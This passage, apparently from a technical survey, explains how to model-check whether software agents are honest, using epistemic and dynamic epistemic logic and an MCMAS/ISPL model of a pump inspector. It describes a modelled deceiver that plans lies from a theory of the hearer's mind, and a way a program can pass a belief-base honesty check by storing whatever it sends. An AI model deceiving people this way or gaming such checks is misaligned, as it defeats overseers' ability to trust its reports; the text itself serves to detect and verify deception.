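In the last row, G is the group in which the agents operate, and inform ⇝ s requires the pump to be sound in every state similar to one where the inspector sends the message. If each state is similar to itself, w5 alone makes this formula false in every state. An inspector with a fallible gauge can never back up the practical claim, just as she can never know the condition of the pump.

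An observer can keep a list of commitments and compare it with the facts without examining any agent's program. If the owner later finds that the pump is faulty, the inspector has broken her objective commitment, and he can demand a repair whether she lied (w7) or was misled by her gauge (w5). That is enough for many commercial purposes, but it does not check honesty. An inspector who lies in w3 has kept her objective commitment, while one who makes an honest mistake in w5 has broken it. Only the subjective commitment classifies these cases correctly, and Singh accepts that observers cannot reliably check it in an open system, where agents come from many designers. At best, an agent may reveal its dishonesty by contradicting itself.

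A designer or auditor with access to the program can do better, provided they settle on one of the three definitions of belief in use.

### Plain knowledge

The simplest choice is to replace B_i with K_i in every formula, but this makes checks on the listener useless. An agent can only know what is true, so K_O s ∧ ¬s is false in every world of every model. A check that the owner never "knows" something false will therefore pass even if the inspector lies to him in every run.

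Checks on the speaker fail for the opposite reason. The inspector never knows whether the pump is sound, so a model checker can return w1 as a counterexample to AG(say_I s → K_I s), even though in w1 the pump is sound, the gauge is right and she reports its reading.

Plain knowledge works as a definition of belief when the sender's local state determines whether the message is true. Suppose the inspector's message is "the gauge reads sound". She always knows the reading, so AG(say_I g → K_I g) is true exactly when she never sends this message after a "faulty" reading. Honesty, truthfulness and knowledge coincide for such reports, which is why Wooldridge's example with x works. A designer can use this by having agents report readings instead of conclusions, but the listener then has to judge how far to rely on the gauge.

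### Knowledge on the assumption that components work

People usually treat a gauge as correct until something suggests otherwise. Alessio Lomuscio and Marek Sergot developed a formalism that can express this, and Raimondi and Lomuscio (2005), in *Automatic verification of multi-agent systems by model checking*, built it into the model checker MCMAS. The modeller divides each agent's local states into "green" states, in which it is working correctly, and "red" states, in which it is faulty. A new operator then says what agent i knows on the assumption that certain named agents are working correctly. It has the same truth rule as K_i, except that it skips every world where one of the named agents is in a red state. If the proposition "correct" is true exactly when all the named agents are in green states, the operator amounts to

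B_i φ = K_i(correct → φ).

Raimondi and Lomuscio tested a protocol in which a sender transmits one bit over a channel that may lose messages, and repeats it until the receiver acknowledges it. They checked whether the sender, on getting an acknowledgement, always knows that the receiver knows the bit. This holds if the receiver's only fault is that it sometimes fails to acknowledge, but not if it may also acknowledge a bit that never arrived. It holds again when the sender's knowledge is evaluated on the assumption that the receiver works correctly. They found the same pattern for the dining cryptographers when one diner may announce the opposite of what the protocol requires.

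If the receiver acknowledges a bit that never arrived, its report is false. On the assumption that the receiver works, the sender then "knows" that the receiver has the bit, even though the bit never arrived. The operator can therefore represent a mistaken listener, which the plain knowledge operator cannot.

For the inspector, the component to rely on is the gauge, and "correct" means that the reading matches the pump:

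B_I φ = K_I((g ↔ s) → φ).

At w5 the inspector can rule out neither w1 nor w5. Of these two worlds, the gauge is right only in w1, where the pump is sound, so B_I s is true at w5 even though the pump there is faulty. At w3 she can rule out neither w3 nor w7. Of these, the gauge is right only in w7, so she believes that the pump is faulty. In every world she believes what the gauge shows. AG(say_I s → B_I s) therefore fails only at w3 and w7, where saying "sound" is a lie, so an honest inspector with a fallible gauge now passes.

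The owner depends on the inspector as well as the gauge. He might assume that the gauge is right (g ↔ s), that the inspector reports the gauge's reading accurately (m ↔ g), both, or neither. His beliefs after the message "sound" depend on these assumptions as follows.

| Owner assumes | Worlds left | What he believes |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | w1, w3, w5, w7 | nothing about the pump or the reading |
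| g ↔ s | w1, w7 | the reading matches the pump, whichever it is |
| m ↔ g | w1, w5 | the gauge reads sound; no view on the pump |
| g ↔ s and m ↔ g | w1 | the gauge reads sound and so is the pump |

Only the owner in the last row can end up with a false belief about the pump's condition. This happens in w3's neighbours w5 and w7, where the pump is faulty, and in w2 and w4 after the message "faulty".

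The green and red states have to be local states of some agent, but the inspector's local state cannot record whether the gauge is right, or she would know the condition of the pump. The gauge should therefore be a separate agent whose local state records whether it has misread. In the initial states, m is false only because nobody has sent anything yet. If the owner assumes m ↔ g there, the only initial state he considers possible is the one in which gauge and pump are both faulty, so he starts out believing that the pump is broken. Replacing m ↔ g with (say_I s → g) ∧ (say_I ¬s → ¬g) solves this, because the new condition is true whenever nothing has been sent.

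A more serious problem arises when an agent discovers that its assumption is false. The definition always satisfies axioms K, 4 and 5, but it satisfies D only while the agent still considers some "correct" world possible. Suppose the owner receives "sound", opens the pump and sees that it is faulty. He now considers only w5 and w7 possible. The gauge is wrong in w5 and the inspector has misreported in w7, so neither world meets his assumption, and K_O(correct → φ) is true for every φ. By this definition he believes that the pump is sound even though he can see that it is faulty. A speaker in this position would pass any honesty check, because she would believe whatever she said.

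It is therefore worth checking AG ¬K_i ¬correct first. Where it fails, the modeller has to give the agent a weaker assumption to fall back on, and the choice affects what the agent then believes. If the owner keeps trusting the gauge, only w7 remains and he concludes that the inspector lied to him. If he keeps trusting the inspector, only w5 remains and he blames the gauge.

Under this definition, an agent also believes everything its information supports, whether or not its program uses it. An inspector program that reads the gauge, stores the value and then picks its message at random still counts as believing what the gauge shows, so on some runs it will be honest by luck.

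### Belief bases

Some programming languages, such as AgentSpeak, have beliefs built in. Anand Rao introduced AgentSpeak in 1996, and Jason is a widely used interpreter for it. Each AgentSpeak agent has a library of plans and a belief base, which is a list of simple statements such as sound(pump). Events such as a new reading or an incoming message trigger a plan, which may add beliefs, delete them or send messages. An agent believes a statement if it is in the belief base, so B_i φ can be checked by looking up φ there. Vieira and colleagues use this definition to give exact rules for how an agent's beliefs change when it receives a message. They acknowledge that the definition formally applies only to AgentSpeak agents. A program with no belief base, such as a language model, needs some other method.

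Such an agent sends a message when it reaches that step in a plan, with no built-in sincerity condition. A programmer can therefore write a plan that sends sound(pump) while the belief base contains the opposite. Whether the agent is honest depends on the program, and a model checker can check it.

Huget and Wooldridge (2004) applied model checking to the conformance problem for agents written in a language called MABLE. MABLE programmers can specify the conditions that a communication language places on each message and have the checker test whether the agents meet them. As Raimondi and Lomuscio describe it, MABLE turns beliefs and other attitudes into nested data structures so that SPIN, a checker with no knowledge or belief operators, can check the agents. Rafael Bordini and colleagues took a similar approach for AgentSpeak.

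Encoding belief bases for an existing checker is laborious, and much of the work has to be repeated for each new agent language. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and others therefore built the Agent Infrastructure Layer, a shared layer of Java classes on which interpreters for several agent languages can run. The checker is an extended version of Java PathFinder, which explores the possible executions of a Java program. In *Gwendolen*, Dennis and Farwer describe a belief-desire-intention language made partly to test this combination. The checker examines the agent program itself, although someone still has to model the program's surroundings, such as the pump.

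A stored list also avoids logical omniscience. The dishonest accountant of the previous section could not lie about a total, but here she can. If her belief base contains the total 1,200 and she reports 1,500, the mismatch is directly visible. However, none of the axioms holds automatically. Unless the interpreter or the programmer prevents it, a belief base may contain a contradiction or lack an obvious consequence of two statements it contains.

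An agent can store beliefs about other agents in the same way. *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues, 2019) describes a deceiver, Donald, who answers questions from an interrogator, Ivan. Donald has beliefs about what Ivan believes, for example that Ivan accepts "if ψ then φ". Before answering, Donald supposes that he says ψ and that Ivan believes him, and works out what Ivan would then conclude. If Donald wants Ivan to reach that conclusion but believes it is false, the answer is a candidate for deception.

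Donald then estimates his chance of success by multiplying how much he thinks Ivan trusts him by how confident he is in his model of Ivan's mind. With values of 0.8 and 0.6, the estimate is 0.48. A "reckless" deceiver, who requires at least 0.25, would go ahead, while a "cautious" one, who requires 0.75, would not. Sarkadi and colleagues hold that if Donald had no model of Ivan's mind, any false belief Ivan formed from his answer would not count as deception.

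A belief base stores B_I B_O s (agent I believes that agent O believes s) as a separate entry, which can be wrong or out of date, while in a Kripke model it follows from the two agents' relations. The deceiver's intention is also easier to find with a belief base, because Donald's desires and selection procedure are part of the program, whereas in the pump model they had to be stipulated.

If sound(pump) is missing from an agent's belief base, the agent may believe that the pump is faulty or have no opinion. Many logic programs use negation as failure, which treats whatever the agent cannot derive as false. Sarkadi and colleagues give their agents this rule too, although they define ignorance separately. If a modeller uses the rule to decide what the inspector believes, an inspector who never reads the gauge is treated as believing that the pump is faulty. Reporting it as sound then counts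 as a lie and reporting it as faulty counts as honest, when both are bullshit. To separate disbelief from ignorance, the modeller should count B_I ¬s as true only if the belief base explicitly contains the negative statement.

Another pitfall is that it is easy to store a sentence. A programmer who wants the inspector to pass the check can have her add sound(pump) to her belief base just before she sends the message "sound". The table compares the outcomes for this message.

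| Test | w1: honest, true | w5: honest, false | w3: lie, true | w7: lie, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K_I s | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| K_I((g ↔ s) → s) | passes | passes | fails | fails |
| sound(pump) stored, following the gauge | passes | passes | fails | fails |
| sound(pump) stored, following the message | passes | passes | passes | passes |

The column headings assume that she trusts her gauge. In the last row the program never lets the reading affect what it stores, so the entry sound(pump) is a belief in name only. A modeller can test for this by combining the stored belief with plain knowledge:

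AG(B_I s → K_I g).

This requires the inspector to store sound(pump) only when she knows that the gauge reads sound. The requirement fails in w3 and w7 if she stores whatever she is about to send. Another remedy, used in work on deception in causal games, is to define an agent's beliefs by what it acts on instead of what it stores.

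## Modelling a lie and its effect on those who hear it

In the pump model, the worlds already include the inspector's possible messages, and the owner's beliefs after a message depend on the protocol and on the assumptions the modeller gives the owner. Dynamic epistemic logic instead starts with a model of the situation before anyone speaks. It treats an announcement as an operation that turns this model into a new one, which represents what everyone believes afterwards, including what they believe about each other.

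The simplest operation is a truthful public announcement, in which everyone hears a true statement φ and all the worlds where φ is false are deleted. The formula [!φ]ψ means that ψ is true after a truthful announcement of φ. If φ is false, nobody can announce it truthfully, so [!φ]ψ counts as true for every ψ.

### A lie in a model with two worlds

The basic example from van Ditmarsch and colleagues has three agents, a, b and c, and one fact, p. In the pump example, p is "the pump is sound", a is an inspector whose gauge is always right, and b and c are joint owners. The model has two worlds, u and v, and p is true only in u. Agent a can tell the worlds apart. Agents b and c cannot, but they know that a can. The actual world is u, and a announces ¬p.

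Treating the lie that ¬p as a truthful announcement would delete the actual world, u, because ¬p is false there, and leave only v. Making an exception for u would not help. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* points out that deleting worlds can never turn knowledge into false belief. Each agent starts with an equivalence relation, so it considers the actual world possible, and deleting other worlds does not change that. After a successful lie, however, the hearer must no longer consider the actual world possible.

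An action model can do this. It is like a Kripke model but has events in place of worlds. Each event has a precondition, a formula that must be true wherever the event happens. Each agent has a relation that gives the events the agent thinks may be taking place. The action model for a's lie has two events.

| Event | Precondition | a considers possible | b and c consider possible |
|---|---|---|---|
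| L: a lies that ¬p | B_a p | L | H |
| H: a honestly announces ¬p | ¬p | H | H |

The event that takes place is L. Agent a knows this, but b and c think it is H.

The new model, called the product, contains every pair of a world and an event in which the world satisfies the event's precondition.

| Pair | Precondition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (u, L) | B_a p is true at u | kept |
| (u, H) | ¬p is false at u | dropped |
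| (v, L) | B_a p is false at v | dropped |
| (v, H) | ¬p is true at v | kept |

An agent considers one pair possible from another if it considered the first pair's world possible from the second's world and the first pair's event possible from the second's event. Agent a can tell both the worlds and the events apart, so from each pair it considers only that pair possible. Agents b and c considered both worlds possible but only the event H, so from either pair they consider only (v, H) possible. Each pair has the same facts as its world.

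The actual world is now (u, L), where p is still true and a still believes it. Agents b and c believe ¬p, because they consider only (v, H) possible and p is false there. At (v, H), every agent believes ¬p and considers only (v, H) possible, so b and c think that all three agents agree on ¬p and know that they agree. Agent a considers only (u, L) possible, and so knows that the lie has deceived b and c. The beliefs of b and c still satisfy KD45, but they no longer satisfy axiom T, because their belief in ¬p is false.

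The lie succeeds because the modeller decided that b and c mistake L for H. This plays the same role as the owner's assumption in the previous section that the inspector reports the gauge accurately. Announcements in a game such as Liar's Dice, where everyone expects bluffing, would need a different action model.

### The axiom for lying

Van Ditmarsch and colleagues also give a set of axioms for lies. To keep them simple, they leave the speaker out of the model. The speaker is an outside observer who knows all the facts, so a lie is a false announcement. The formula [¡φ]ψ means that ψ is true after the lie that φ. If φ is true, the observer cannot tell this lie, so the formula counts as true. The lie deletes every link to a world where φ is false but keeps all the worlds.

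The main axiom is

[¡φ]B_i ψ ↔ (¬φ → B_i[!φ]ψ).

In words, if φ is false, agent i believes ψ after the lie that φ exactly when i already believes that ψ would be true after a truthful announcement of φ. The hearer takes the lie for the truth, so the lie operator on the left becomes a truth operator inside the belief on the right.

Suppose the observer lies that p, and we want to know whether agent i then believes p. The axiom turns [¡p]B_i p into ¬p → B_i[!p]p. A plain fact is always true after someone announces it truthfully, so B_i[!p]p is true in every world, and i always believes the lie. Lying doesn't change plain facts, as another axiom states: [¡φ]p ↔ (¬φ → p).

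These are called reduction axioms because each one moves an announcement operator closer to the plain facts or removes it. Applying them repeatedly turns any formula about the effects of a lie into one that contains only B_i and logical connectives. A model checker can then evaluate this formula in the original model, without constructing the model that results from the lie.

The axioms also show when a lie makes the hearer's beliefs inconsistent. Let ⊥ be a formula that is false in every world. By the truth rule for belief, B_i ⊥ is true only if i considers no world possible, and in that case B_i ψ is true for every ψ, so i believes everything. Putting ⊥ for ψ in the main axiom gives

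[¡φ]B_i ⊥ ↔ (¬φ → B_i[!φ]⊥).

Since ⊥ is never true after an announcement, [!φ]⊥ can be true only when a truthful announcement of φ is impossible, which means when φ is false. So one can replace [!φ]⊥ with ¬φ:

[¡φ]B_i ⊥ ↔ (¬φ → B_i ¬φ).

Wherever the observer can tell the lie, the hearer therefore ends up believing everything if and only if it already believed ¬φ. The same calculation for truthful announcements gives [!φ]B_i ⊥ ↔ (φ → B_i ¬φ). In both cases, whether the hearer ends up believing everything depends on whether the announcement contradicts its beliefs, not on whether the announcement is true.

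After a's lie, b believes ¬p. If someone else then truthfully announces p, b considers no world possible and so believes everything.

Van Ditmarsch and colleagues see their result as support for Hannah Arendt's claim that constant lying destroys people's sense of the difference between truth and falsehood. But the hearers in their model believe everything, while Arendt was describing cynics who refuse to believe anything.

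### A lie by an agent in the model

Checking whether an agent is honest requires modelling its beliefs, so Van Ditmarsch includes the speaker, agent a, in the model. An announcement that φ is honest if a believes φ (B_a φ), a lie if a believes ¬φ (B_a ¬φ), and a bluff, his term for bullshit, if a believes neither. An outside observer who knows every fact cannot bluff, and any lie it tells is false. An agent in the model can also tell a lie that happens to be true, as the inspector does in w3.

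One might try to represent a's lie that p as an outside observer's lie that B_a p. But then a hears and believes the announcement too. In the two-world model, suppose v is the actual world, so that p is false and a knows it. The observer's lie deletes every link to v, because B_a p is false there. Since v was the only world that a considered possible, a now believes everything. Van Ditmarsch's solution is to leave the speaker's links alone and delete only the hearers' links to worlds where B_a φ is false. Writing ¡_a φ for a's lie that φ and !_a φ for a's honest announcement, the axioms are

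[¡_a φ]B_b ψ ↔ (B_a ¬φ → B_b[!_a φ]ψ)

[¡_a φ]B_a ψ ↔ (B_a ¬φ → B_a[¡_a φ]ψ).

Hearer b reasons as if a had been honest, while a reasons from the fact that it lied.

With the speaker in the model, it also takes more to make the hearer's beliefs inconsistent. Repeating the earlier derivation with the first of these axioms gives

[¡_a φ]B_b ⊥ ↔ (B_a ¬φ → B_b ¬B_a φ).

When a lies, b now comes to believe everything only if b already believed that a did not believe φ. Suppose the owner has seen that the pump is faulty, and the inspector tells him it is sound. If he thinks her gauge may be wrong, he can accept that she believes what she says and conclude that she is mistaken. For the same reason, an undecided hearer comes to believe φ only if he trusts the speaker's judgement as well as her honesty.

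### Sceptical and revising hearers

This does not help b in the two-world example, because b knows that a cannot be mistaken about p. It also does not help when b directly observes that p is true. Van Ditmarsch describes two ways to keep such hearers' beliefs consistent.

A sceptical hearer ignores an announcement that contradicts what it already believes. The action model for this needs an extra event for unbelievable announcements, with precondition B_i ¬φ, which the hearer recognises when it happens. With one hearer and an outside speaker, this event leaves the hearer's beliefs unchanged. With two hearers, the model needs seven events, since one hearer may find the announcement believable when the other does not. A hearer who rejects the announcement may still change its beliefs about the other hearer. For instance, if b believes ¬p but thinks c may be undecided, then after an announcement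 of p, b considers it possible that c now believes p.

Sometimes the speaker cannot tell whether the hearer will find a lie believable. Van Ditmarsch illustrates this with a riddle in which Anne and Bill each receive a natural number (zero included), and both know that the numbers differ by one. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3. Anne lies by saying, "I know your number." Bill does not believe her, because he knows that she has 2 or 4 and could not know his number with either. But Anne thought that he might have 1. With 1, he could have believed her, because she might have had 0 and would then have known his number.

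A credulous Bill would now believe everything, while a sceptical Bill would still think Anne has 2 or 4. Van Ditmarsch adds, informally, that Bill has reason to favour 2, because if she had 4, Anne would have known that he could not believe her.

A hearer who revises its beliefs gives up an old belief that conflicts with the new one. In the model, each agent ranks the worlds it cannot rule out from most to least plausible. The agent believes whatever is true in the most plausible of these worlds, and knows only what is true in every world it cannot rule out. An announcement of φ moves the worlds where φ is true above those where it is false, but deletes no worlds, so the hearer can go back to a world it had ranked lower.

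The following table compares the three kinds of hearer. Each starts undecided about p, and an outside observer first lies that ¬p and then truthfully announces p.

| Hearer | After the lie that ¬p | After the truthful announcement of p |
|---|---|---|
| Credulous | believes ¬p | believes everything |
| Sceptical | believes ¬p | still believes ¬p |
| Revising | believes ¬p | believes p |

The sceptical hearer stays consistent but also stays deceived, because it keeps believing whatever it heard first, while the revising hearer believes whatever it heard last. Van Ditmarsch mentions the film *The Invention of Lying*, in which a man asserts something, denies it, then asserts it again, and his listeners believe him every time. Revising hearers would do the same, since these models don't include a record of how often a speaker has lied.

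### Working out what went wrong

When the speaker is in the model, events also have a plausibility ranking. A charitable hearer considers it most plausible that the speaker is honest, less plausible that she is bluffing and least plausible that she is lying. In the product, world-event pairs are ranked first by the plausibility of their events, then by the earlier ranking of worlds if their events are equally plausible.

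Suppose the owner initially thinks the gauge is more likely to be right than wrong. The inspector, who trusts the gauge, then tells him that the pump is sound. She always has a belief about the pump, so she cannot be bluffing. The owner now ranks the four worlds in which she sends this message as follows.

| Rank | World | Pump | Gauge reads | Inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | w1 | sound | sound | honest and right |
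| 2 | w5 | faulty | sound | honest but mistaken |
| 3 | w7 | faulty | faulty | lying |
| 4 | w3 | sound | faulty | lying, but what she says is true |

At first he believes that the pump is sound, as in w1. If he then opens the pump and finds a fault, w1 and w3 are ruled out. The most plausible world left is w5, so he concludes that the inspector was honest but the gauge was wrong. If he later finds a record showing that the gauge read "faulty", only w7 remains, and he knows that she lied.

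If we instead define his beliefs by assuming that the gauge and the inspector both work, as in the previous section, he believes everything once he sees the faulty pump, just as a credulous hearer does. But his knowledge is still consistent, so he knows that one of the two has failed, although not which. A credulous hearer with no worlds left cannot work out that something malfunctioned.

The owner blames the gauge rather than the inspector only because the modeller ranked lies as less plausible than faulty gauges. This choice matters if the check is meant to show that the owner will detect a lie. With this ranking, a lying inspector can rely on the owner to blame the gauge until the owner sees the reading. With the opposite ranking, the owner would accuse an honest inspector whose gauge had failed.

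### Lies that become true

In the same riddle, suppose that Anne first says honestly that she does not know Bill's number, and Bill then lies that he knows hers. Anne thinks he has 1 or 3. He learned from her announcement that she does not have 0, so he could know her number only if he had 1. She therefore wrongly concludes that he has 1 and announces that she knows his number. Bill can now tell that she has 2, because she would not have believed him if she had 4. His claim to know her number has therefore become true.

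Bill's lie became true only after Anne replied, but some lies become true as soon as the hearer believes them. Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang (2018), in *True Lies*, call φ a true lie if, whenever φ is false, announcing it makes it true. They assume an outside speaker and a credulous hearer. Since announcements do not change plain facts, a true lie has to be at least partly about beliefs. Their example is p ∨ B_i p, which in the pump case could be the message

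"The pump is sound, or you believe that it is."

Suppose the pump is faulty and the owner is undecided. Both parts of the message are then false. The owner knows that he does not believe the pump is sound, so if he accepts the message, he has to conclude that the pump is sound. He then believes this, which makes the second part of the message true, although the pump is still faulty.

The simpler lie "You believe that the pump is sound" also becomes true, but only because it makes the owner's beliefs inconsistent. He knows that he does not believe the pump is sound, so accepting the message leaves him with no possible worlds. He then believes every statement, including that the pump is sound.

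Ågotnes and colleagues contrast such lies with a Chinese story about the general Pang Juan. His enemy carved "Pang Juan dies under this tree" on a tree and waited in ambush. Pang Juan lit a torch to read the words, which gave away his position, and he died there. The carving came true, but not because of its content, since he would have died whatever it said. Lies can also change facts through what people do. For example, two friends are hesitating about going to a party, and both go because someone falsely tells each that the other is going. Modelling this requires events that change facts as well as beliefs.

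True lies affect when one should check for honesty. In the pump model, the honesty formula tests the inspector's beliefs just after she sends a message. For messages about the pump, testing them just before would give the same result. But suppose she tells the owner "The pump is sound, or you believe that it is". She believes this is false before she sends it and true afterwards, because she expects him to believe her, so the check would count her lie as honest.

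A check can also mistake an honest statement for a lie. If the pump is sound and the owner does not believe it, the speaker can honestly tell him, "The pump is sound and you do not believe it." Once he accepts this, it is no longer true, so a check against her later beliefs would count it as a lie. For messages about the hearer's beliefs, the modeller should therefore compare the message with what the speaker believed just before sending it, as the preconditions of an action model do.

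## Building the model and running the check

To check the inspector, MCMAS takes one text file that describes the agents and lists the formulas to test. The file is written in ISPL (Interpreted Systems Programming Language), which has a section for each part of an interpreted system. *MCMAS v1.2.2*, a user manual from the SAIL research group at Imperial College London, gives the full grammar, which the listing below follows. In the listing, the inspector may send either message, regardless of what she reads.

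### The pump in ISPL

```
Agent Environment
  Vars:
    pump : {sound, faulty};
  end Vars
  Actions = {idle};
  Protocol:
    Other : {idle};
  end Protocol
  Evolution:
  end Evolution
end Agent

Agent Inspector
  Vars:
    reading : {sound, faulty};
    sent : {none, sound, faulty};
  end Vars
  Actions = {tell_sound, tell_faulty, idle};
  Protocol:
    sent=none : {tell_sound, tell_faulty};
    Other : {idle};
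  end Protocol
  Evolution:
    sent=sound if Action=tell_sound;
    sent=faulty if Action=tell_faulty;
  end Evolution
end Agent

Agent Owner
  Vars:
    heard : {none, sound, faulty};
  end Vars
  Actions = {idle};
  Protocol:
    Other : {idle};
  end Protocol
  Evolution:
    heard=sound if Inspector.Action=tell_sound;
    heard=faulty if Inspector.Action=tell_faulty;
  end Evolution
end Agent

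Evaluation
  s if Environment.pump=sound;
  said_sound if Inspector.sent=sound;
  said_faulty if Inspector.sent=faulty;
  gaugeok if Environment.pump=Inspector.reading;
  reportok if Inspector.sent=none or
              Inspector.sent=Inspector.reading;
end Evaluation

InitStates
  Inspector.sent=none and Owner.heard=none;
end InitStates

Formulae
  -- 1. honesty
  AG((said_sound -> K(Inspector, gaugeok -> s)) and
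     (said_faulty -> K(Inspector, gaugeok -> !s)));
  -- 2. truthfulness
  AG((said_sound -> s) and (said_faulty -> !s));
  -- 3. the owner never believes a falsehood
  AG((K(Owner, (gaugeok and reportok) -> s) -> s) and
     (K(Owner, (gaugeok and reportok) -> !s) -> !s));
  -- 4. no lie succeeds
  AG(!(said_sound and K(Inspector, gaugeok -> !s) and
       K(Owner, (gaugeok and reportok) -> s)) and
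     !(said_faulty and K(Inspector, gaugeok -> s) and
       K(Owner, (gaugeok and reportok) -> !s)));
end Formulae
```

An agent's variables make up its local state. The pump's condition is a variable of the Environment, an agent that ISPL reserves for the surroundings. Other agents can see an Environment variable only if the modeller declares it observable. For example, adding the line "Lobsvars = {pump};" to the inspector would let her see the pump's condition.

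Where the protocol allows several actions, as it does before the inspector has sent anything, MCMAS explores all of them. "Other" covers every local state that the earlier lines leave out. In the evolution section, the assignment on the left takes effect in the next state if the condition on the right holds in the current one. All agents act at once in every step.

Every agent's evolution section can refer to the other agents' actions, but an agent knows only what its own local state retains, so the owner needs the variable "heard". The inspector needs "sent" because propositions in the Evaluation section can refer to variables but not to actions. If her beliefs could change after she spoke, the modeller should reset "sent" to "none" one step later so that the honesty formula tests only the moment of sending.

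The initial states are all the states that satisfy the condition under InitStates. There are four, because the condition does not restrict the pump or the reading.

ISPL has an operator for knowledge, K, but none for belief, so the formulas express belief as knowledge under the assumption that certain components work. The inspector assumes that the gauge is right (gaugeok). The owner assumes this too, and also that the inspector reports the reading accurately (reportok). Formula 4 counts a lie as successful if the owner believes it, even if it happens to be true.

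With the listing saved as pump.ispl, the command "./mcmas -c 1 pump.ispl" starts the check. MCMAS prints TRUE or FALSE for each formula and the number of reachable states. With the option -c 1, it also prints a counterexample for each failed formula where it can compute one.

### How the checker finds the answer

The program first finds the reachable states. It starts with the initial states, adds every state that one step can produce from those it already has, and repeats this until nothing new appears. In the pump model, the first round gives 4 states, the second brings the total to 12, and the third adds none, so the search stops. Only these 12 of the 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations of variable values can occur. In some of the other 24, the owner has heard a message that nobody sent.

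It then evaluates each formula from the inside out and finds the set of states where each part is true. For K_i φ, Raimondi and Lomuscio give a procedure with three steps:

1. Find the set X of reachable states where φ is false.
2. Find the set Y of reachable states that agent i cannot tell from some state in X.
3. Return all the reachable states that are not in Y.

The formula K(Inspector, gaugeok -> s) expresses the inspector's belief that the pump is sound. Within it, gaugeok -> s is false where the gauge is right and the pump is faulty. Among the eight worlds in which she has sent a message, this gives X = {w7, w8}. She cannot tell w3 from w7 or w4 from w8, so Y = {w3, w4, w7, w8}. The procedure returns the remaining worlds, w1, w2, w5 and w6, which are the four where the gauge reads "sound". It treats the initial states the same way.

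For a large model, listing these sets state by state would take too much memory, so MCMAS stores them as binary decision diagrams. It first encodes each state as a string of bits. The pump needs one bit, the inspector's six local states need three and the owner's three local states need two. Each set of states becomes a Boolean function of these six bits, and the function returns 1 for states in the set and 0 for all others.

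A binary decision diagram represents such a function as a graph. Starting at the top, one tests the bits in a fixed order and follows the branch for each bit's value until reaching 0 or 1. The program merges identical parts of the graph and skips any bit that makes no difference. Raimondi and Lomuscio's example is a ∧ (b ∨ c), whose truth table has eight rows but whose diagram has only three branching points. If a is 0, the answer is 0. If a is 1, the answer is 1 when b is 1 and the value of c when b is 0.

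With diagrams, the second step of the procedure for K_i also takes little computation. The set X above is "pump faulty and reading faulty". To find the states that the inspector cannot tell apart from those in X, the program drops the bits she cannot see, which leaves "reading faulty", and keeps the reachable states in which the reading is faulty. It does not need to list the pairs of states that she confuses.

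At the end, the program compares the set of states where the whole formula is true with the set of all reachable states. The formula passes if the two are the same.

### Results for four inspectors

Small changes to the listing produce three more systems. For an inspector who always says "sound", the first line of her protocol becomes "sent=none : {tell_sound};". For an honest inspector, two lines replace it:

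```
sent=none and reading=sound : {tell_sound};
sent=none and reading=faulty : {tell_faulty};
```

A perfect gauge requires one more condition under InitStates, "and Environment.pump=Inspector.reading". The other three systems have a fallible gauge.

The results below are hand calculations from the definitions, not output from MCMAS.

| Inspector | Reachable states | 1. Honesty | 2. Truthfulness | 3. Owner never believes a falsehood | 4. No lie succeeds |
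|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, perfect gauge | 4 | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Honest, fallible gauge | 8 | passes | fails in w4, w5 | fails in w4, w5 | passes |
| Always says "sound" | 8 | fails in w3, w7 | fails in w5, w7 | fails in w5, w7 | fails in w3, w7 |
| Free to say either | 12 | fails in w2, w3, w6, w7 | fails in w2, w4, w5, w7 | fails in w2, w4, w5, w7 | fails in w2, w3, w6, w7 |

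In every row, formulas 2 and 3 fail in the same worlds, because this owner believes whatever he hears and so has a false belief about the pump exactly when the message is false. Formulas 1 and 4 also match, because the inspector always has an opinion about the pump, so she is lying whenever she is not honest, and the owner always believes her. The two formulas about the owner would add information only if he had other evidence, such as a second inspector.

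For honesty in the last system, MCMAS could return a run that ends in any of the four failing worlds. The one that ends in w3 is the easiest to misread:

1. In the initial state the pump is sound and the gauge reads "faulty". Nobody has sent or heard anything.
2. The inspector performs tell_sound, while the Environment and the owner do nothing.
3. In the new state "sent" and "heard" are both "sound". This is w3.
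4. The inspector cannot tell w3 from w7, since her reading and her message are the same in both. In w7 the gauge is right and the pump is faulty, so K(Inspector, gaugeok -> s) is false in w3.

Only the fourth step shows that the sender did not believe her message. The first three look harmless because the owner receives a correct message about a sound pump. The graphical interface for MCMAS uses black arrows for steps in time and red arrows to link states that an agent cannot tell apart.

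A counterexample to formula 4 takes more work to read because it depends on beliefs that the agents do have, and one state is not enough to establish that an agent believes something. To confirm that the owner believes the lie in w3, one has to check all four worlds he considers possible and find that w1, where the pump is sound, is the only one where both of his assumptions hold.

A counterexample can come from a mistake in the model or the formula rather than a fault in the agent. If the real inspector's software copies the reading into the message automatically, the run above cannot happen in practice, and the mistake is in the modelled protocol. If the run can happen but nobody would object to it, the formula is too strict. The option -s helps check the modelled protocol, since it lets the user step through the model by hand and choose each action.

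### A published check: the receiver that acknowledges too soon

Raimondi and Lomuscio's bit transmission example, used earlier to illustrate knowledge under correct functioning, is also a check on a false report, because an acknowledgement in effect means "I have received the bit".

Of their two faulty receivers, the first may fail to acknowledge the bit, and the second may acknowledge it before it has arrived. The two formulas are

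(1) AG(recack → K_S(K_R(bit = 0) ∨ K_R(bit = 1)))

(2) AG(recack → K̂_S(K_R(bit = 0) ∨ K_R(bit = 1))).

Here recack means that the sender S has received an acknowledgement, R is the receiver, and K̂_S is what S knows assuming R is working correctly. In MCMAS, the only check that failed was (1) for the second receiver.

There is a simple run in which (1) fails. The sender's bit is 0, and in the first step the channel loses it but delivers messages from the receiver. The receiver sends an acknowledgement anyway, and the sender gets it even though the receiver does not know the bit. The sender then stops transmitting, so the receiver will never learn the bit. The first receiver's silence is less harmful because the sender keeps sending the bit.

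The second receiver's local state records whether a bit has arrived, so the receiver knows that its acknowledgement is false. This makes the acknowledgement a lie under the two-part definition, although Raimondi and Lomuscio describe the receiver as faulty, not dishonest. The definition applies whether the cause is a programming error or a plan to mislead the sender.

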